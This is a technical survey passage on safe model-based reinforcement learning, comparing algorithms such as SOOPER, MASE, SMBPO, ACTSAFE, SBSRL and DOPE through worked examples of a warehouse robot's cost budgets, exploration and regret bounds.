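In the proof, the robot stays on the fallback for the rest of the episode after switching, because low-cost episodes have to offset high-cost ones. Suppose the fallback's expected cost of 1.8 units comes from adding 0 half the time and 3.6 the other half. With the 3 units accumulated before the switch, the totals are 3 and 6.6, which average 4.8. If the robot returned to the learned policy whenever the fallback had added 0, and used the spare budget until its total reached 4.9, the average would be (4.9 + 6.6)/2 = 5.75.

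Computing Q_t exactly would again require the worst plausible model. SOOPER simulates the fallback in the best-guess model instead and adds a penalty of λ‖σ_n‖ at every step. Wendl and colleagues prove that the result is at least as high as the worst plausible cost if

λ = C̄ · κ/(1 − κ) · (1 + √d_x) β/σ_w,

where κ is the discount factor and C̄ is the larger of the highest cost per step and the highest value of the kernel. This estimate errs on the side that the safety proof permits, but it can err by a lot. With κ = 0.99, four state components, β = 7.5, C̄ = 1 and noise of half a centimetre, λ is about 4,500 per centimetre. For the penalties alone to fit into the storeroom budget of 0.05 collisions, σ_n would have to stay below about a nanometre all along the route. With such a penalty, the robot would switch to the fallback at the first step of every episode. That is perfectly safe, but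 it would learn only what the detour can teach it.

The rollout rule ensures safety, so SOOPER can train the learned policy without any constraint. A simulated episode ends when the robot would switch to the fallback, and the agent then receives the lowest reward that the fallback could plausibly earn from there. The agent therefore benefits from switching only if the fallback is the better choice. This avoids the game between policy and worst-case model, so SOOPER can use ordinary reinforcement learning methods for training.

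### The budget and the failure probability

The guarantee contains two small numbers, d and δ, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode. The total cost is then either 0 or 1, so its expected value equals the probability of a violation, as Thomas, Luo and Ma note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022). With d = 0.02, the robot may collide in up to 2% of its episodes.

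Over 1,000 episodes, that budget allows about 20 expected collisions without violating any guarantee. If the robot uses its whole budget each time, the chance of no collisions in all 1,000 episodes is 0.98 to the power 1,000, or about two in a billion. For a 95% chance of no collisions, the budget would have to be about 0.00005 per episode.

The failure probability δ concerns the model instead. With δ = 0.05, there is a chance of up to 5% that the bands miss f* somewhere during learning, and then d limits nothing. In the worst case the robot collides every time. The unconditional risk of a collision in any one episode is therefore at most

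0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069,

or about 0.07, which is more than three times the budget.

The collisions behind the 7% average are very unevenly distributed, though. If a hundred robots each learn for 1,000 episodes, ninety-five have calibrated models and may collide 20 times each on average, or 1,900 times in all. The other five could collide in every episode, which adds 5,000. Cutting the budget to zero would remove only the 1,900. Cutting δ to 0.001 would reduce the worst-case total from 6,900 to about 2,100, and in the earlier example this raised β only from 7.5 to 8.2. A designer who worries about the total number of collisions should therefore look at δ first. The calculation assumes that the norm bound B and the kernel are correct, since δ doesn't include the chance that the designer got them wrong.

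If each unsafe step costs 1, a budget above 1 does not limit the chance that an episode includes a violation. LAMBDA's experiments use Safety-Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, with a budget of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. A robot with 25 unsafe steps in every episode is within this budget. So is a robot that spends one episode in forty entirely in unsafe states and has no unsafe steps in the rest. Both average 25 unsafe steps per episode, but the first violates safety in 100% of its episodes and the second in 2.5%.

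It does limit how often violations happen. On average, at most 2.5% of steps are unsafe, and at most one episode in twenty can have 500 or more unsafe steps. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* says that such a cost can be read as a bound on the probability of visiting harmful states. With a budget of 25, this reading holds for a randomly chosen step but not for a whole episode.

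### Limits that hold at every step

For some uses, limiting the average cost isn't enough. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a rover on Mars, where one violation may end the mission. They require the cost g(s, a) of every step to stay below a limit b, which may change from step to step. This can also express a strict limit on an episode's total cost. If the total may be at most 20 units and the agent has used 17, b is 3 for the next step. Unlike SOOPER's budget, such a limit has to hold in every episode.

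MASE needs a band around the cost function instead of the dynamics. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true cost g must lie within Γ(s, a) of the estimated cost at every state and action. The agent may take only actions whose estimated cost plus Γ is at most b. Suppose b = 0.30. An action with an estimate of 0.20 and Γ = 0.05 is allowed, since its cost is at most 0.25. One with an estimate of 0.22 and Γ = 0.15 isn't, because its cost could be as high as 0.37. The safety proof is the same as before, with the cost function replacing f*.

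The agent can still reach a state in which no action passes the test. MASE then uses an emergency stop, which ends the episode and returns the agent to the start. It also gives the action that led to that state a penalty of c/Γ, where c is a constant and Γ is the smallest uncertainty among the actions available in that state. With c = 1, the penalty is 20 points if that uncertainty is 0.05 and 2 points if it is 0.5. Early in learning, many stops happen only because the bands are wide, so a heavy penalty would teach the agent to avoid harmless places. MASE recalculates old penalties as the bands shrink.

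In two Safety-Gym tasks with a limit of 20, MASE stayed within the limit in every episode, including during training, but its final reward was lower than for methods that repeatedly broke the limit. Wachi and colleagues attribute the lower reward to the stops, which keep the agent from exploring.

MASE needs no model of the dynamics for its safety guarantee because it assumes an emergency stop that is available in every state and always succeeds. Wendl and colleagues object that such an action can effectively stop time. A robot moving at 2 m/s a few centimetres from a shelf cannot brake before hitting it. Wachi and colleagues reply, in effect, that a person can often step in, but they concede that this is expensive in hazardous places, where the agent would have to learn its own way back to safety. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* requires that, under every plausible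 model, the planned trajectory start in a known safe set, respect the limits on the way and return to the set.

Thomas and colleagues call a state *irrecoverable* if nothing bad has happened yet but every possible sequence of actions leads to a violation, as when a car is moving too fast and is too close to a pedestrian to stop in time. They assume that the violation follows within H steps of reaching such a state. For a car, H is roughly the time it takes to stop. An agent that plans at least H steps ahead can foresee the violation.

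Their algorithm, SMBPO, has no separate budget. Once the agent enters an unsafe state, it receives −C at every step for ever. Thomas and colleagues prove that every safe action then scores higher than every unsafe one if

C > (r_max − r_min)/κ^H − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step and κ is again the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and κ = 0.99, C has to exceed 0.11 for H = 10 and 1.73 for H = 100. A longer delay needs a larger penalty because the agent can collect more reward before the violation, and because discounting shrinks a penalty that comes later.

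This seems to remove the guesswork about how many points to subtract for a collision. It works because Thomas and colleagues assume dynamics without noise, so a safe action always leaves a sure way to avoid violations. If every route through the storeroom has some chance of a collision, the designer again has to decide how much risk a given reward is worth. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to noisy dynamics, in which the designer chooses the acceptable chance of a violation, but they don't test it.

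When the dynamics are unknown, SMBPO's theorem also requires calibration. The model predicts a set of possible next states, which must always contain the true one, and the agent scores each action by the worst state in the set. Under the theorem, the agent's choice is then safe in any state where at least one action's worst-case score is no lower than the score for earning r_min forever. Far from the data, the sets are large and there may be no such action, so the problem of the missing initial policy recurs in individual states. In the working version of SMBPO, Thomas and colleagues average over the models instead of taking the worst case, because averaging performed better in their experiments. The theorem doesn't cover that version, which had far fewer violations than its competitors but still had some.

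MASE and SMBPO can guarantee safety at every step because MASE assumes a stop that always works despite any noise, and SMBPO assumes dynamics without noise. Under Gaussian noise, every step has a tiny chance of throwing the robot into a shelf, so no policy can rule out a collision. A policy can still meet a limit on expected cost despite that chance. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both use expected cost and leave limits on individual states to future work.

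## Why can a safe and calibrated agent still miss the best policy?

Pessimism keeps the agent within budget by limiting which policies it may run. Those policies also determine what data it gets, so the limit can keep the agent from ever learning that a better policy is safe. This can happen even if the model stays well calibrated.

### Three routes and a polished floor

Suppose the robot delivers parcels across a larger storeroom. Each step within 20 cm of a shelf counts 1 against its budget of 5 per trip. Part of the floor is polished, and the robot doesn't know how well its wheels grip there. Its plausible set contains only two dynamics functions, one with good friction on the polished part and one with bad friction. The friction is actually good, so the set contains the true dynamics and the model is well calibrated.

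| Route | Expected reward | Expected cost, good friction (the truth) | Expected cost, bad friction | Does a trip reveal the friction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, around on the carpet | 6 | 1 | 1 | No |
| B, shortcut over the polished floor | 10 | 4 | 9 | Yes |
| C, detour over a polished corner | 3 | 2 | 3 | Yes |

The best safe policy is B, which earns 10 points at a cost of 4, but its pessimistic cost is 9, so the robot may not take it. Being optimistic, the robot chooses A, worth 6 points, over C, worth 3. The trip over the carpet leaves both dynamics functions in the plausible set, so the robot chooses A again next time. After 1,000 trips it has kept to its budget every time and its model has always contained the true dynamics, yet its cumulative regret is 4,000 points. A single trip along C would have earned 3 points less than A, but the robot could then have taken B on every later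 trip and earned 4 points more each time.

Without a constraint, optimism keeps the agent from missing the best policy. The best policy is always among the candidates, and a well-calibrated model never gives it an optimistic score below its true reward. The agent picks the policy with the highest optimistic score, so if that policy turns out worse than the best one, the agent must have overestimated it, and running it provides the data to correct the estimate. With a constraint, the best policy may be missing from the candidates. The robot predicts the reward of A exactly, so it has no error to correct, but it still earns 4 points less than it would with the best policy.

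Vignola and colleagues likewise write that optimism alone is not sufficient under constraints. As and colleagues add that Thompson sampling, which plans with one plausible model drawn at random, doesn't solve the problem either. In the example, A beats C whichever model is drawn. As and colleagues also note that most model-based methods for safe learning, including LAMBDA, optimize reward only over policies already considered safe. The 2022 conjecture therefore needs some further condition to guarantee the best safe policy.

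### When a coin toss is enough

The outcome changes if the robot may randomise. Let it take B with probability p and A otherwise. If friction is bad, the expected cost per trip is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 9 = 1 + 8p,

which is within the budget of 5 as long as p is at most one half. The expected reward is 6 + 4p, or 8 points at p = ½. Since 8 is more than 6, the optimistic planner chooses the fair coin, although nothing in its objective rewards learning. The robot then has a 97% chance of taking B at least once in its first five trips. The first time it does, it discovers that friction is good. The pessimistic cost of B drops to 4, and the robot takes B on every trip from then on.

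A limit d on expected cost permits such trials whenever some certified policy has a pessimistic cost c below d. If the untried policy has a pessimistic cost of C, the robot may try it with probability (d − c)/(C − c).

An optimistic planner won't always use this freedom, though. Suppose A costs 5 instead of 1. To try B, the robot has to mix it with something that has a lower cost, such as staying parked, which has no cost and earns nothing. If it takes B five times in nine and stays parked otherwise, its pessimistic cost is exactly 5, but it earns only 5.6 points. No other mixture of A, B, C and staying parked beats A, so the robot always takes A and never learns about the friction.

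Some agents also can't choose by flipping a coin. Both As et al. and Vignola et al. define a policy as a function from states to actions, so a robot following their definition has to pick A, B or C without randomizing. Random wheel slips could occasionally have the same effect as a coin flip, but a designer can't count on them to have the right probability.

If the limit has to hold in every episode, randomising doesn't help. Under bad friction, a robot that follows the fair coin would take a trip with a cost of 9 about half the time, and low-cost trips along A wouldn't offset it.

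SOOPER falls somewhere in between. Its policies are random and its budget applies to expected cost, but it checks each action after the policy has drawn it. If the coin comes up B, the robot still has to show that it can drive onto the polished floor and then retreat within budget. It may be able to, in which case it can learn about the friction from the first metre of the shortcut.

### Three ways to expand

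Driving along C to gather data is an example of *expansion*, which means collecting data to enlarge the certified safe set, whether or not doing so is expected to bring reward. Three recent algorithms do this in different ways. The table applies a simplified version of each to the first trip, when the robot may take only A or C. The model's uncertainty σ, summed over a trip, is assumed to be 0 along A and 2 along C.

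| Rule for choosing a trip | Score of A | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic reward alone | 6 | 3 | A |
| ACTSAFE, early phase: uncertainty alone | 0 | 2 | C |
| SOOPER: reward plus 2 × uncertainty | 6 | 7 | C |
| SBSRL: reward, with an uncertainty of at least 0.5 | Not allowed | 3 | C |

ACTSAFE first ignores the reward for a fixed number of episodes. During this phase, it picks the certified policy with the largest expected sum of ‖σ‖ over the episode, under whichever plausible model makes that sum largest. As the uncertainty shrinks, more policies pass the pessimistic test. After the phase ends, the agent pursues reward among them. Wendl and colleagues object that the agent must first train a policy unrelated to its task, and that its reward in the meantime can be arbitrarily low. If the phase lasts ten trips, the robot could take C every time and earn 70 points less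 than it would have along B.

SOOPER adds a bonus of (λ_explore + λ_expand)‖σ_n‖ to the reward at every step instead of using a separate phase, and this bonus fades as the model improves. In the example, the combined weight must exceed 1.5 for C to beat A. A bonus would also help the coin-tossing robot for which A costs 5, because any bonus above 0.8 points for a trip along B makes B worth including in the mixture. Wendl and colleagues derive formulas for the weights in their proof. Vignola and colleagues reply that such weights need careful tuning in practice, because the agent may otherwise explore too little or spend its time on uncertainty that doesn't matter for the task.

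SBSRL, the algorithm of Vignola and colleagues, leaves the reward unchanged and instead adds a constraint that the expected uncertainty, summed over the steps of a trip, must reach a threshold. Among the policies that qualify, the agent takes the one with the highest reward under its best-guess model, without optimism. The constraint has no effect if the most rewarding policy is already informative enough. For example, if A crossed a polished strip with a total uncertainty of 0.6, the robot could take A and learn about the friction on the way. Once no certified policy reaches the threshold, the agent stops learning, drops the constraint and keeps the most rewarding certified policy. In the example, this happens after one trip along C, and the robot then takes B.

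This saves the designer from weighing uncertainty against reward, but the threshold can be very strict. In the theory it is

ε σ_w / (2 G_max T β_n),

where ε is the shortfall in reward that the designer will accept and G_max is the highest reward or cost of a single step. With ε = 1, G_max = 1, fifty steps, β_n = 7.5 and noise of half a centimetre, the threshold is about 0.0007 cm for the whole trip. Every certified policy has to fall below it before the agent stops, including routes to corners of the storeroom where nobody ever wants a parcel.

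### When further expansion can't pay

An older algorithm tests whether further expansion is worthwhile. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) considers an agent, such as a Mars rover, on a grid of squares. The rover knows how it moves, but it has to learn how safe each square is and how much reward it offers. It models reward with one GP and safety with another, and every square it enters must meet a safety threshold.

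The rover's *pessimistic safe space* contains the squares that meet the threshold even at the lower end of the safety band. The rover must also be able to reach these squares and return from them safely, since it could otherwise get stuck on a safe square surrounded by cliffs. The *optimistic safe space* uses the upper end of the band, so it contains every square that might turn out to be safe. The rover enters only the pessimistic space. It first enlarges this space by visiting squares where a reading could certify more squares as safe, starting with the one whose safety is most uncertain. Then it looks for the highest reward within the space.

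Full expansion can take many steps. Wachi and Sui therefore let the rover plan an imaginary journey through the optimistic space. Squares outside the pessimistic space get their highest plausible reward, and squares inside it get their lowest. If the best journey still stays inside, further expansion can't lead to a better one, and the rover can stop expanding and start maximizing reward. In the storeroom, B might earn 10 points and A earns 6, so the robot should keep expanding. If B could earn at most 5.5, the robot could stop at once without learning about the friction. Neither ACTSAFE's expansion phase nor SBSRL's stopping rule makes this comparison.

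Wachi and Sui also propose a faster version, which weights each uncertain square by its probability of being safe. This version doesn't guarantee a nearly optimal reward, because the rover may give up on a high-reward area that has only a small chance of being safe.

### Safe policies that the agent can never certify

Without route C, none of these methods could help a robot that has to choose a single route. It could drive only along A, where it would learn nothing about the friction. The *reachable safe set* is the set of policies that an agent can eventually certify by starting from its initial safe policies and trying only certified ones. This set contains all three routes when C is available but only A when it isn't, so without C the robot can never certify B, even though B is safe.

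As and colleagues define the reachable set in rounds, starting from the initial safe policies. Each round adds every policy π for which the set already contains some policy π′ with

J_c(π′, f*) + D(π, π′) ≤ d − ε.

D limits how much the expected cost can differ between two policies, based on how far apart their actions are. The margin ε allows for the remaining model error. With a budget of 5 and ε = 0.5, the agent can add any policy within a distance of 1.5 from a policy that costs 3. The safe set grows outwards in steps like this, so it can't cross a wide gap between safe policies.

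Such gaps can arise naturally, for example when a ridged floor shakes the robot towards the shelves, most strongly at medium speed. Suppose the expected cost is 1 at 0.5 m/s, 12 at 1.0 m/s and 1 at 1.5 m/s, and reward increases with speed. A robot that starts slowly can speed up gradually, but it has to stop accelerating as the expected cost approaches 5. More slow runs won't show that running at 1.5 m/s is safe, because they provide too little information about that speed, as in the earlier example of the sliding robot.

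Vignola and colleagues therefore compare their final policy only with policies connected to the initial ones by an unbroken path of safe policies. Every policy on the path must stay below the budget by a margin ξ, which covers errors from limited data and from sampling. At a cost of 12 at 1.0 m/s, the path is blocked whatever the margin. If that cost were 4.9, a margin of 0.2 would block the path, but a margin of 0.05 would not. A smaller margin requires more data and more sampled models.

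Prior knowledge can sometimes get the agent across the gap. If the designer knows the formula for the shaking except for the stiffness of the wheels, slow runs reveal the stiffness, and the agent can then use the model to certify the fast run directly. Choosing between policies at random can also work if the limit applies to expected cost. Any random mixture of two policies within budget is also within budget on average, so the safe set has no gaps once it includes these mixtures.

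In SOOPER, what the agent can reach depends on the fallback policy. Suppose the best route runs through a narrow aisle. Entering the aisle incurs a cost of 1 and driving on to the end adds 3, for a total of 4, which is within the budget of 5. But the fallback would reverse out of the aisle past all the shelves, at a cost of 6. The check at the entrance gives 1 + 6 = 7, which is over budget, so the robot always turns back. Better data can't change this, because 7 is the true cost of entering and then retreating.

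Wendl and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the fallback's cost from every state is no higher than the best policy's. They explain that without this assumption, SOOPER converges only to the best policy that the fallback makes reachable. They also assume that the best policy leaves some of the budget unspent. A policy with a true cost of 5 would have a pessimistic cost above 5 while any relevant uncertainty remained.

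### The equilibrium between zone and model

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* gives a general account of where safe exploration ends in noise-free environments with limits that must hold at every step. A *feasible zone* is a set of state-action pairs in which the agent can remain forever. Every state in the zone satisfies the limits, and every next state possible under the model has at least one action in the zone.

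A more accurate model permits a larger zone, and a larger zone provides data from more places. The paper's algorithm, SEE, alternates between finding the largest zone for the current model and using data from that zone to make the model as certain as possible. The zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain, so if there are finitely many states and actions, the process must reach an *equilibrium*, where neither can improve any further.

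The robot that always takes A would be at such an equilibrium if C didn't exist. With C available it isn't, because it could still collect useful data safely. The robot behaves the same way in both cases, but a better exploration rule would help only when C is available.

The paper also proves that a zone can grow beyond the largest one for the current model only if the agent rules out some possible next state for a state-action pair outside the zone. Since all the data come from inside the zone, this requires an assumption that links the dynamics inside to those outside. SEE assumes a known Lipschitz constant, which caps how fast the dynamics can change from one pair to another. The true constant was 1.73 in one test, where the agent had to keep a simple moving object within limits on its position and speed.

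| Assumed Lipschitz constant | Share of the true maximum zone that the agent found |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 0.84% |

All four values are valid upper limits, so the model was well calibrated every time, but an overestimate of 16% stopped the exploration almost at once. The agent's initial knowledge mattered just as much. With the true constant, the agent found the whole zone when it started with an exact model of a small region around the resting point, but only 0.04% of it when it started with an exact model of the resting point alone.

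On a pendulum task, the agent found about 52% of the maximum zone with the default settings. The equilibrium itself may have been that small, or SEE may have stopped short of it, since the algorithm only approximates the most certain model. (Finding that model exactly is an NP-hard problem.)

When the constant is unknown, the paper recommends starting with an overestimate and lowering it until the result is reasonable, but never below the true value. To help estimate that value from recorded data, the paper suggests a statistical method that extrapolates from the steepest changes found in samples of transitions. If two recorded transitions differ by more than the assumed constant allows, the constant is too low. Finding no such pair doesn't prove that it is high enough, because the dynamics may change faster where the robot has no data.

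### Do safety filters ruin exploration?

A *safety filter* checks every action an agent proposes and replaces unsafe ones. An engineer can add one to almost any learning algorithm. As and colleagues warn that filters ensure safety but can make exploration arbitrarily bad. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* criticises filters for usually relying on hand-designed limits that are too strict. In the storeroom, exploration suffers if the robot keeps proposing B and the filter keeps sending it along A, because the robot then never touches the polished floor.

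*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen et al.) seems to prove the opposite. In its theorem, an agent that learns behind a safety filter ends up with as much reward as the best safe policy, even if it doesn't know the filter exists.

The theorem applies to problems in which the probability of failure must be exactly zero. It relies on the largest set of states in which the agent can remain forever without failing. The filter must be perfect, meaning that it allows every action that is certain to keep the agent in this set and replaces every other action with an allowed one. The filter must not change over time, and training must always start inside the set. The rewards must be bounded, and the learning algorithm must converge on ordinary unconstrained problems.

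The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. Every action is safe in this filtered environment, so an ordinary algorithm can learn there safely. The best safe policy is still available, because a perfect filter never changes that policy's actions. Any policy the agent learns is also safe when it runs behind the same filter. The highest reward in the filtered environment therefore equals the highest reward of any safe policy.

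Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated driving tasks, using filters learned in simulation. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback, and allowed the action if the car could still reach a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. With this filter, the car had no violations in either task, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of two standard methods without a filter. A second filter, which relied on a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than the standard methods did.

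The theorem and the warning are compatible because they concern filters based on different information. A perfect filter for the storeroom would have to be based on the fact that the friction is good, which the robot can only find out by driving along C. A filter based on the plausible set would block B. A would then be the best policy left, and a convergent algorithm would settle on it. The designer could update the filter as data come in, but the theorem requires a fixed filter, and the robot would still need a reason to drive along C.

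The zero-failure requirement also rules out the coin. Oh and colleagues reject budgets on expected cost because such budgets allow rare catastrophes in single episodes. Under the Gaussian noise in the theory of ACTSAFE, SOOPER and SBSRL, however, no action is certain to be safe, so the requirement leaves the largest safe set empty.

SOOPER's switch to the fallback is a kind of safety filter. Because it relies on an uncertain model, it blocks some safe actions at first. The bonus for uncertainty encourages the robot to collect the data that make this filter less strict.

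## What has been proved about reaching the best safe policy?

A safe agent that pursues only reward may never collect the data needed to certify the best policy. In each convergence proof, the agent therefore has another reason to explore. The clearest result is that the agent can reach the best of all safe policies in problems small enough to write out as a table. For continuous states and actions, the theorems either compare the agent with a smaller set of policies or make stronger assumptions about its starting policy.

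### Finite problems

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, consider problems with S states, A actions and T steps per episode. Suppose the storeroom is a grid of 20 squares, the robot has four moves, and a trip lasts 10 steps. The robot doesn't know how likely each move is to take it to each square, so it counts. If a tenth of its moves east from some square ended one square to the north, its estimate p of that probability is 0.10. After n such moves, the band around the estimate has a half-width of

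√(4p(1 − p)L/n) + 14L/(3n), with L = ln(2SATN/δ),

where N is the total number of episodes. With a million episodes and δ = 0.05, L is about 24. After 100 moves the half-width is above 1, so the band rules out nothing. After 10,000 moves it is about 0.04.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, all these bands contain the true probabilities. The robot learns about a move from a square only by making that move there, and it keeps separate counts for each step of the trip. Calibration therefore comes from counting alone, and the proof needs no kernel or norm bound, but what the robot learns on one square doesn't help it on other squares.

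The algorithm, DOPE, starts from a baseline policy with an expected cost of d_b, which is below the budget d. The agent has to know both the policy and the exact value of d_b. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the baseline for a fixed number of episodes.
2. Before each later episode, it adds a penalty to the estimated cost of every uncertain state-action pair and a bonus to its estimated reward.
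3. It picks a policy together with the plausible transition probabilities that suit it best, so that reward plus bonus is as high as possible while cost plus penalty stays within d.

LAMBDA evaluates reward under one plausible model and cost under another. DOPE uses the same favourable model for both, which would be unsafe without the penalty. For each state-action pair, the penalty includes T times the summed half-widths of the bands. Bura and colleagues prove that the expected cost under the true probabilities exceeds the expected cost under the favourable ones by no more than the penalties accumulated along the way, so the true expected cost is at most d. DOPE needs the baseline phase because the penalties are so large at first that even the baseline may fail the test.

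### Why optimism works again

The bonus is roughly T/(d − d_b) times the penalty, and a short calculation shows why that is the right size. Suppose each step earns at most 1 point and the best safe policy uses the whole budget. Pessimism adds u to its cost, so its pessimistic cost is d + u and it fails the test. As in the earlier coin-toss example, though, the robot may mix it with the baseline, taking the best policy with probability

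α = (d − d_b)/(d − d_b + u).

Running the baseline the rest of the time loses at most (1 − α)T points, and the mixture's bonus is αuT/(d − d_b). Both equal uT/(d − d_b + u), so the bonus offsets the largest possible loss. For example, with d = 5, d_b = 1, u = 4 and T = 10, the robot follows the best policy half the time, loses at most 5 points and gets a bonus of 5.

The mixture's optimistic score is therefore at least the true reward of the best safe policy. This restores the usual argument for optimism, which the constraint had broken. If the planner's choice earns less than the best safe policy, the difference comes from the bonus or from an overly favourable model, and both shrink as the robot revisits the same squares.

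In the earlier storeroom example where route A used the whole budget, any bonus above 0.8 points made the robot try B. With staying parked as the baseline, the same reasoning gives B a bonus of 10.

With probability at least 1 − 5δ, every policy that DOPE runs is within budget, and its cumulative regret grows no faster than

S T³ √(AN)/(d − d_b),

apart from logarithmic factors. The comparison is with the best of all safe policies. There is no restriction to a reachable set, because a random mixture can give any policy at least a small weight.

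For the 20-square storeroom with a slack d − d_b of 4, the formula gives a regret bound of 10,000√N points over N trips. A trip earns at most 10 points, so the bound is informative only after a million trips, and the bound on the average shortfall per trip drops below 1 point only after a hundred million. The baseline phase takes on the order of S²AT⁴/(d − d_b)² trips, or another million. If the baseline's cost were 4 instead of 1, the slack would shrink to 1, making the regret bound four times as high and the baseline phase sixteen times as long.

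Bura and colleagues compare this with OptCMDP, an algorithm that may exceed the budget while it learns. Its reward regret is of order S T² √(AN), but its total overspending can grow at the same rate. Going by these bounds, staying safe multiplies the regret by T/(d − d_b), or 2.5 in the example. An earlier safe algorithm, OptPess-LP, uses the bonus but not the favourable transition model, and its regret bound is larger than DOPE's by a factor of √S.

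The robot's real state has four continuous components. Dividing each into 100 values would give a hundred million states, far too many to learn one at a time.

### ACTSAFE learns first and chooses afterwards

Gaussian processes let the robot learn about many states at once. The convergence theorem that As and colleagues prove for them begins with the same kind of limit on cost differences as before, now in terms of the model's uncertainty. For every policy π and every plausible f,

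|J_c(π, f) − J_c(π, f*)| ≤ T · C_max · E[Σ (1 + √d_x) β_n ‖σ_n(s_t, a_t)‖/σ_w],

where the expectation is over real episodes. The same holds for reward. If a policy visits only familiar states, all plausible models nearly agree on what it costs and what it earns.

In its early phase, ACTSAFE runs the certified policy with the most uncertainty along its path. Since σ never grows as data come in, the largest remaining uncertainty can't exceed the average of the largest uncertainties in earlier episodes. The agent has been visiting roughly those most uncertain places, and the information gain γ limits the total uncertainty it can encounter there. After N episodes, the summed uncertainty of any policy certified at the start of the phase is therefore at most a constant times β√(γ/N).

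Once this brings the error in every such policy's cost below ε, the pessimistic costs are at most ε too high, and the agent can add nearby policies to the certified set. These policies add new uncertainty, so the agent repeats the process. After H rounds, the certified set contains every policy that an agent could reach in H expansions if it knew all costs to within ε.

Finally, the agent chooses the certified policy with the highest *worst-case* reward. The best policy in the reachable set has a worst-case reward at most ε below its true reward. The chosen policy's worst-case reward is at least as high as that policy's, and its true reward can't be lower than its worst case. Its true reward is therefore at most ε below that of the best reachable policy.

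This differs from the programme in the 2022 conjecture, which maximises optimistic reward. The difference matters for newly certified policies. Suppose a familiar policy earns between 79 and 80 points under the plausible models, and a newly certified one earns between 40 and 95. An agent using the worst-case rule picks the familiar policy, while an agent using an optimistic rule picks the new one and may earn only 40.

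An optimistic agent could run the new policy and learn from the result if it performs worse than expected. The practical version of ACTSAFE does this in its later phase, but the theorem covers a different version, which is optimistic only about how much the agent can learn from an episode.

### What the bound amounts to

The early phase has to last for n* episodes, the smallest number for which

n*/(γβ⁴) ≥ (H + 1) T⁶ C⁴ d_x σ_0²/(ε² ln(1 + σ_0²/σ_w²)),

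with C = (1 + √d_x) · max(C_max, R_max, σ_0), where σ_0 is the model's uncertainty before any data. The sixth power arises because the error in a policy's value contains T³ and shrinks only with the square root of the number of episodes.

A robot might have four state components, 50 steps per episode, at most 1 unit of reward and cost per step, σ_0 = 1 cm and noise of half a centimetre. If it needs nine expansions and the designer accepts a shortfall of 1 point, the formula would require about 10¹⁸ episodes, even if the information gain stayed at 10, with β = 7.5. At one episode per second, that is about 30 billion years. Episodes of 10 steps would reduce the requirement to about 6 × 10¹³ episodes. The appendix also divides C by the noise level, which the theorem's statement doesn't do. Dividing by it would multiply both episode counts by 16.

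The bound gives a sufficient number of episodes, but far fewer may be enough. In their experiments with Gaussian processes, As and colleagues let the agent explore for ten episodes. The theorem is more useful for showing that some finite number is enough. Because β⁴ grows like γ², that guarantee requires γ³ to grow more slowly than the number of episodes.

### Why the horizon isn't in the exponent

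T⁶ is bad, but without Gaussian noise the usual argument gives a bound that grows exponentially with the horizon, because the bound depends on how far apart the real and modeled trajectories can get. For example, two robots might follow the same policy from the same spot, one under f* and the other under a model that is off by 0.001 cm at every step. If each step also magnifies any existing distance between them by 20%, they may be 45 cm apart after 50 steps and 4 km apart after 100.

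With Gaussian noise, one can avoid tracking the distance between the two robots. If the noise has a standard deviation of half a centimetre, shifting its distribution by 0.001 cm hardly changes it. One can therefore pair the robots' random slips so that they land on exactly the same spot in about 99.92% of steps, and no distance builds up as long as they do. The chance that they ever separate in 50 steps is at most about 4%, and separating changes the cost by at most 50, so the expected costs differ by at most 2. Doubling the horizon multiplies this bound by four.

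Vignola and colleagues assume Gaussian noise for this reason, but the pairing argument makes the bounds worse as the noise gets smaller, even though a real robot would probably be easier to learn with less noise. With the constant from the appendix, halving the noise to a quarter of a centimetre would make ACTSAFE's early phase about nine times as long, for the same γ and β.

### SOOPER's cumulative regret

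ACTSAFE's theorem concerns the final policy only. Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER's regret over all N episodes of learning is at most of order

γ^(7/2) √N,

where γ is the information gain from about N ln N readings.

The proof splits the lost reward into two parts. The first is lost because the rollout rule interrupts even the best policy while the model is uncertain, and the second because the agent hasn't yet found the best policy to run under that rule. An interruption happens only if the pessimistic penalty uses up the remaining budget, δ_c. By Markov's inequality, the chance of this is at most the average penalty divided by δ_c. For example, if δ_c is 0.5 and the average penalty is 0.05, the chance is at most 10%. As the average penalty approaches zero, so does the chance of an interruption.

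In each episode, both losses are at most a weight times the uncertainty summed over that episode. The weight grows like β⁶, or γ³, and the uncertainty summed over all episodes grows like √(γN). Multiplying the two gives γ^(7/2)√N, so the exponent of γ is 7/2.

The average shortfall per episode goes to zero only if γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N, which is only 100 after 10¹⁴ episodes. The table shows when the bound first becomes smaller than N, ignoring constants and assuming that an episode can lose at most 1 point.

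| What the robot has to learn | Growth of γ with the number of readings | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| One unknown slope | Logarithm | About 10¹⁰ |
| A smooth function of one input | Logarithm squared | About 10²⁵ |
| A smooth function of six inputs | Seventh power of the logarithm | About 10¹²⁰ |

The last row covers a robot with four state components and two motor commands. With less smooth Matérn kernels, γ can grow like a power of N, and the theorem is then informative only if the exponent is below 1/7.

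The constants are also large, and one of them reflects how the proof works. The robot never carries out an action that the rule blocks, so it needs another way to find out that the action is safe. Wendl and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the fallback's preferred command, within the permitted range, so that the fallback sometimes takes the action the best policy would have taken.

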